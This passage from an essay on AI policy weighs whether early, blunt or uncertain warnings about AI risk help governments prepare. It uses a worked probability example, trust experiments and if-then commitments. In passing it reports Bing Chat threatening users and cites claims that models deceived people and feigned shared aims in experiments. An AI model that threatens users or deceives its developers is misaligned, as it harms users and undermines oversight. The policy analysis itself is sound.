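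The best way to address both problems is to prepare procedures before technical requirements. A law can specify who may order a company to withdraw a model, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and how the company can appeal. These procedures will still be useful if the danger takes an unexpected form. Technical rules can start strict and loosen as evidence comes in, as they did for recombinant DNA research after the Asilomar conference.

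There is good historical evidence that officials suffer when companies withhold what they know. From 1954, American tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not implying that AI companies have the same motives. Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of several AI companies have warned about their own products.

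But companies that speak freely about future dangers can be much less open about present faults. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. They also quote legal advice warning companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice may have no record to share, even if it later wants to.

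Another objection is that officials already hear plenty about AI, mostly from people with a commercial interest in it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to American regulators, describes the risk of "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. This risk is a reason to want more independent informants, and government testers who can check what the companies claim, rather than a reason for anyone to keep quiet.

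These arguments also support a private warning, which would inform officials just as well and frighten fewer voters. But outsiders can't correct a private claim, and the Mythos recall grew out of private conversations. The most serious objection to warning early is that the warning itself may bring on a harsh rule, and the recall is the best example of this.

### An example with invented numbers

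Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI incident in the next few years. Suppose also that if nobody has warned the government, it responds to an incident with harsh rules 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of harsh rules is then 0.30 × 0.80, or 24 percent.

Now suppose people do warn the government, and it prepares. Because it has better options ready, it responds to an incident with harsh rules only 30 percent of the time, which gives 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percent. But the warning might frighten officials into harsh rules straight away. If the chance of that is *q*, the overall chance of harsh rules is:

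*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.09

This is less than 24 percent only if *q* is below 0.15 ÷ 0.91, or about 16 percent. Below that level, someone whose only aim is to avoid harsh rules should want people to give the warning.

The threshold moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Assumptions | Harsh rules without a warning | Harsh rules after an incident, with a warning | Warning helps if *q* is below |
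|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24% | 9% | 16% |
| The government prepares only half the time | 24% | 16.5% | 9% |
| The chance of an incident is 10% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Preparation cuts the chance of an incident to 20% | 24% | 6% | 19% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because governments often hear a warning and do nothing. The third row shows that the argument is weaker for people who think an incident is unlikely, since they have less to gain from preparation.

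The example also shows why exaggeration matters. If a plain warning has a 10 percent chance of setting off harsh rules at once, the total chance is about 18 percent, which is better than silence. If an exaggerated warning has a 20 percent chance, the total is about 27 percent, which is worse than silence. But the arithmetic can't rule out the possibility that only an exaggerated warning would get the government to prepare at all.

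Evidence could improve some of these numbers. The incident reports that state laws now require will show how often small things go wrong but will be less informative about rare large accidents. Historians with enough cases could estimate how governments respond to disasters with and without preparation. Three Mile Island fits the 80 percent assumption, while the Morris worm and leaded petrol suggest it is too high.

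The chance that a warning immediately causes a harsh measure is the easiest number to study, because there have been several prominent warnings. Five examples are the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Only the Mythos announcement was followed by a harsh government measure within a few months. The rate is therefore 20 percent if the announcement caused that measure, and zero if Amazon's report of a fault caused it instead. Five overlapping cases aren't enough to tell whether the true figure is above or below 16 percent.

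The example makes no distinction between harsh rules that are more and less bad, and it leaves out the harm that an incident does. Including the lives saved by preparation would strengthen the case for warning, though including the trust that people lose by raising false alarms would weaken it.

### How bluntly to warn

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei asks people to discuss the risks soberly and avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He also asks people to admit that they might be wrong, and governments to impose no more burden than necessary.

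In the essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appeared in one country around 2027. He thinks a competent security official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century. He concludes that the people closest to the technology should begin by telling the truth about it.

People who favour light regulation liked Amodei's advice on restraint. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) treats it as support for laws that expire automatically and for limiting intervention to "proven, empirical risks". That goes further than Amodei, who supported disclosure laws for dangers not yet proven and wrote that strong evidence of danger would justify equally strong rules.

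By June, Amodei thought the evidence now existed. He proposed that outside examiners test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. He added that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. He rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing, and called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should".

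The two essays are consistent, because in January he had said that stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence. But he had not said what evidence would be enough, so readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview met a standard he already held or whether he would have asked for stricter rules by the summer anyway.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on people who took their own survival as proof that the danger was overblown. He objects to blaming those who gave the starkest warnings, though he concedes that the pause letter was a mistake and that several bills set their computing thresholds too low. He thinks most of the people giving warnings have been remarkably restrained, and writes that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." In his view, Amodei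 weakens his own message by writing about "autonomy risks" when he means that AI might take over.

Mowshowitz has the better account of the backlash, since industry interests and a change of government are enough to explain most of it. Amodei is right that careless proposals gave opponents easy targets, and Mowshowitz largely agrees. California shows that governments can listen to restrained language. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they were uncertain whether the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, but that the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious if they are. Just over three months after they published their work, Governor Newsom signed a law citing it. He had earlier vetoed a bill sponsored by a group known for its blunt statement on extinction. The blunt warnings may still have helped, because without them there might have been no bill to veto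 and no request for expert advice.

Other campaigners think warnings should start with harms that people can see. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Behaviour outside the trial looks similar. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to a protest in London in February, while one petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures.

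These results are about what moves ordinary citizens, and politicians may respond to a different message. ControlAI's tiny staff used the argument about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Leading with a more popular harm is also risky, because someone who fears losing control of AI but campaigns about water supplies may get only a rule about water. But campaigners may not have to choose, since one worry did not displace the other in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

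### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often hide their doubts because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this expectation in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

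The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by three quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect. The range lowered it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant, and had practically no effect on trust in the report's writers. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the writers, but the second experiment did not replicate that result. One likely reason the range did less damage is that readers can see from a range how wrong the figure could be, but have to imagine it when given only the vague sentence.

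In a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. Trust in the source matters more for someone who expects to give many warnings.

People who warn governments should use numbers, where they exist, instead of phrases such as "there is considerable uncertainty". METR did this when it gave a range for how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Probabilities also led to better decisions in the experiment on salting icy roads.

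These studies apply imperfectly to warnings about AI. The two on trust concerned present facts that someone could in principle check, and people think differently about uncertainty in the future. The ranges were also narrow. The unemployment range extended about 5 percent either side of the central figure. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width made little difference, but estimates of extinction risk vary far more than that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a figure more than 30 times the superforecasters' median. Readers might reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows how large the risk is.

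### What evidence should a government wait for?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers similarly argued that year that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Almost everyone supports using evidence, but people disagree about what governments should do while there is little of it.

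Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutritional information. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI. State laws have since added several.

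They also warn that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to safety warnings. In the 1960s, a doctor urged Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. Casper and colleagues find the doctor's words hard to tell apart from recent arguments about AI. The resemblance is a good reason for suspicion, but people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that proved imaginary. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, though they don't make the article's argument wrong.

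The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the seventeen-author article and a lead writer of the California report, which recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They say evidence should include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. That example is too easy, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effect from well-tested theory, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of advanced AI.

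Opponents of process rules fear that the information companies disclose will become the basis for stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials, which is how democracy should work. Their reply depends on officials reading the information correctly. An official who mistakes a company's precautionary "high" rating for proof of danger could impose a harsh rule even if the company's disclosures were accurate. Published explanations of what a test can and can't establish would reduce that risk.

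### Rules that tighten when evidence appears

Governments could also agree in advance what evidence would justify stricter rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes such promises, called if-then commitments: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer must delay the model.

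The Carnegie Endowment's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The rule would apply if a model could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, enough advice to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to protect the model's weights from terrorists, and could offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. People could support this rule without agreeing on when, or whether, models will gain this ability. Those who think it will happen soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who think it never will would expect to pay for little more than the testing.

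The weak point is the test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A conclusive experiment would ask novices to make a real one, so researchers have to either use harmless substitutes, which is slow and expensive, or give the model a quick biology quiz. The quiz is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails it is probably safe, but one that passes may still be no use to a terrorist.

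In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy of its kind, promising to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which also influenced the laws in California, New York and the EU. When Anthropic reviewed the policy in February 2026, it reported that the conditions had prompted it to build better safeguards, including filters against requests about weapons, but had done little to create agreement about the risks. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low, but it couldn't show that the danger was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

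The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But the uncertain results gave it only a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same, and it said governments had been slow to act. It then dropped its promise to pause, citing competition and the lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he appreciated its honesty. This was a failure of voluntary promises more than of conditional rules. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted that companies would not give up large commercial opportunities on their own, and had called for regulation once the methods matured.

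A law would bind competitors too, but people could still dispute whether a model had met the condition. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that AI has already met conditions people would have set in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour or pretending to share its developers' aims, and that nobody paused. Someone could reply that those conditions would have been badly chosen, since models can deceive people in experiments without being able to do much harm. But developers could say the same about any condition once a model has met it. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* records a related objection to a treaty built on such conditions: countries would race to the limit and then hope they could stop.

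Legislators could reduce both problems by setting the condition short of the danger and deciding beforehand what happens when a test is inconclusive. For example, the law could require the stricter safeguards for 90 days after an unclear result while independent examiners ran a better test. The requirement would then lapse unless they found stronger evidence. Developers would sometimes pay for safeguards they didn't need, but they would know how long the requirement could last and what would end it.
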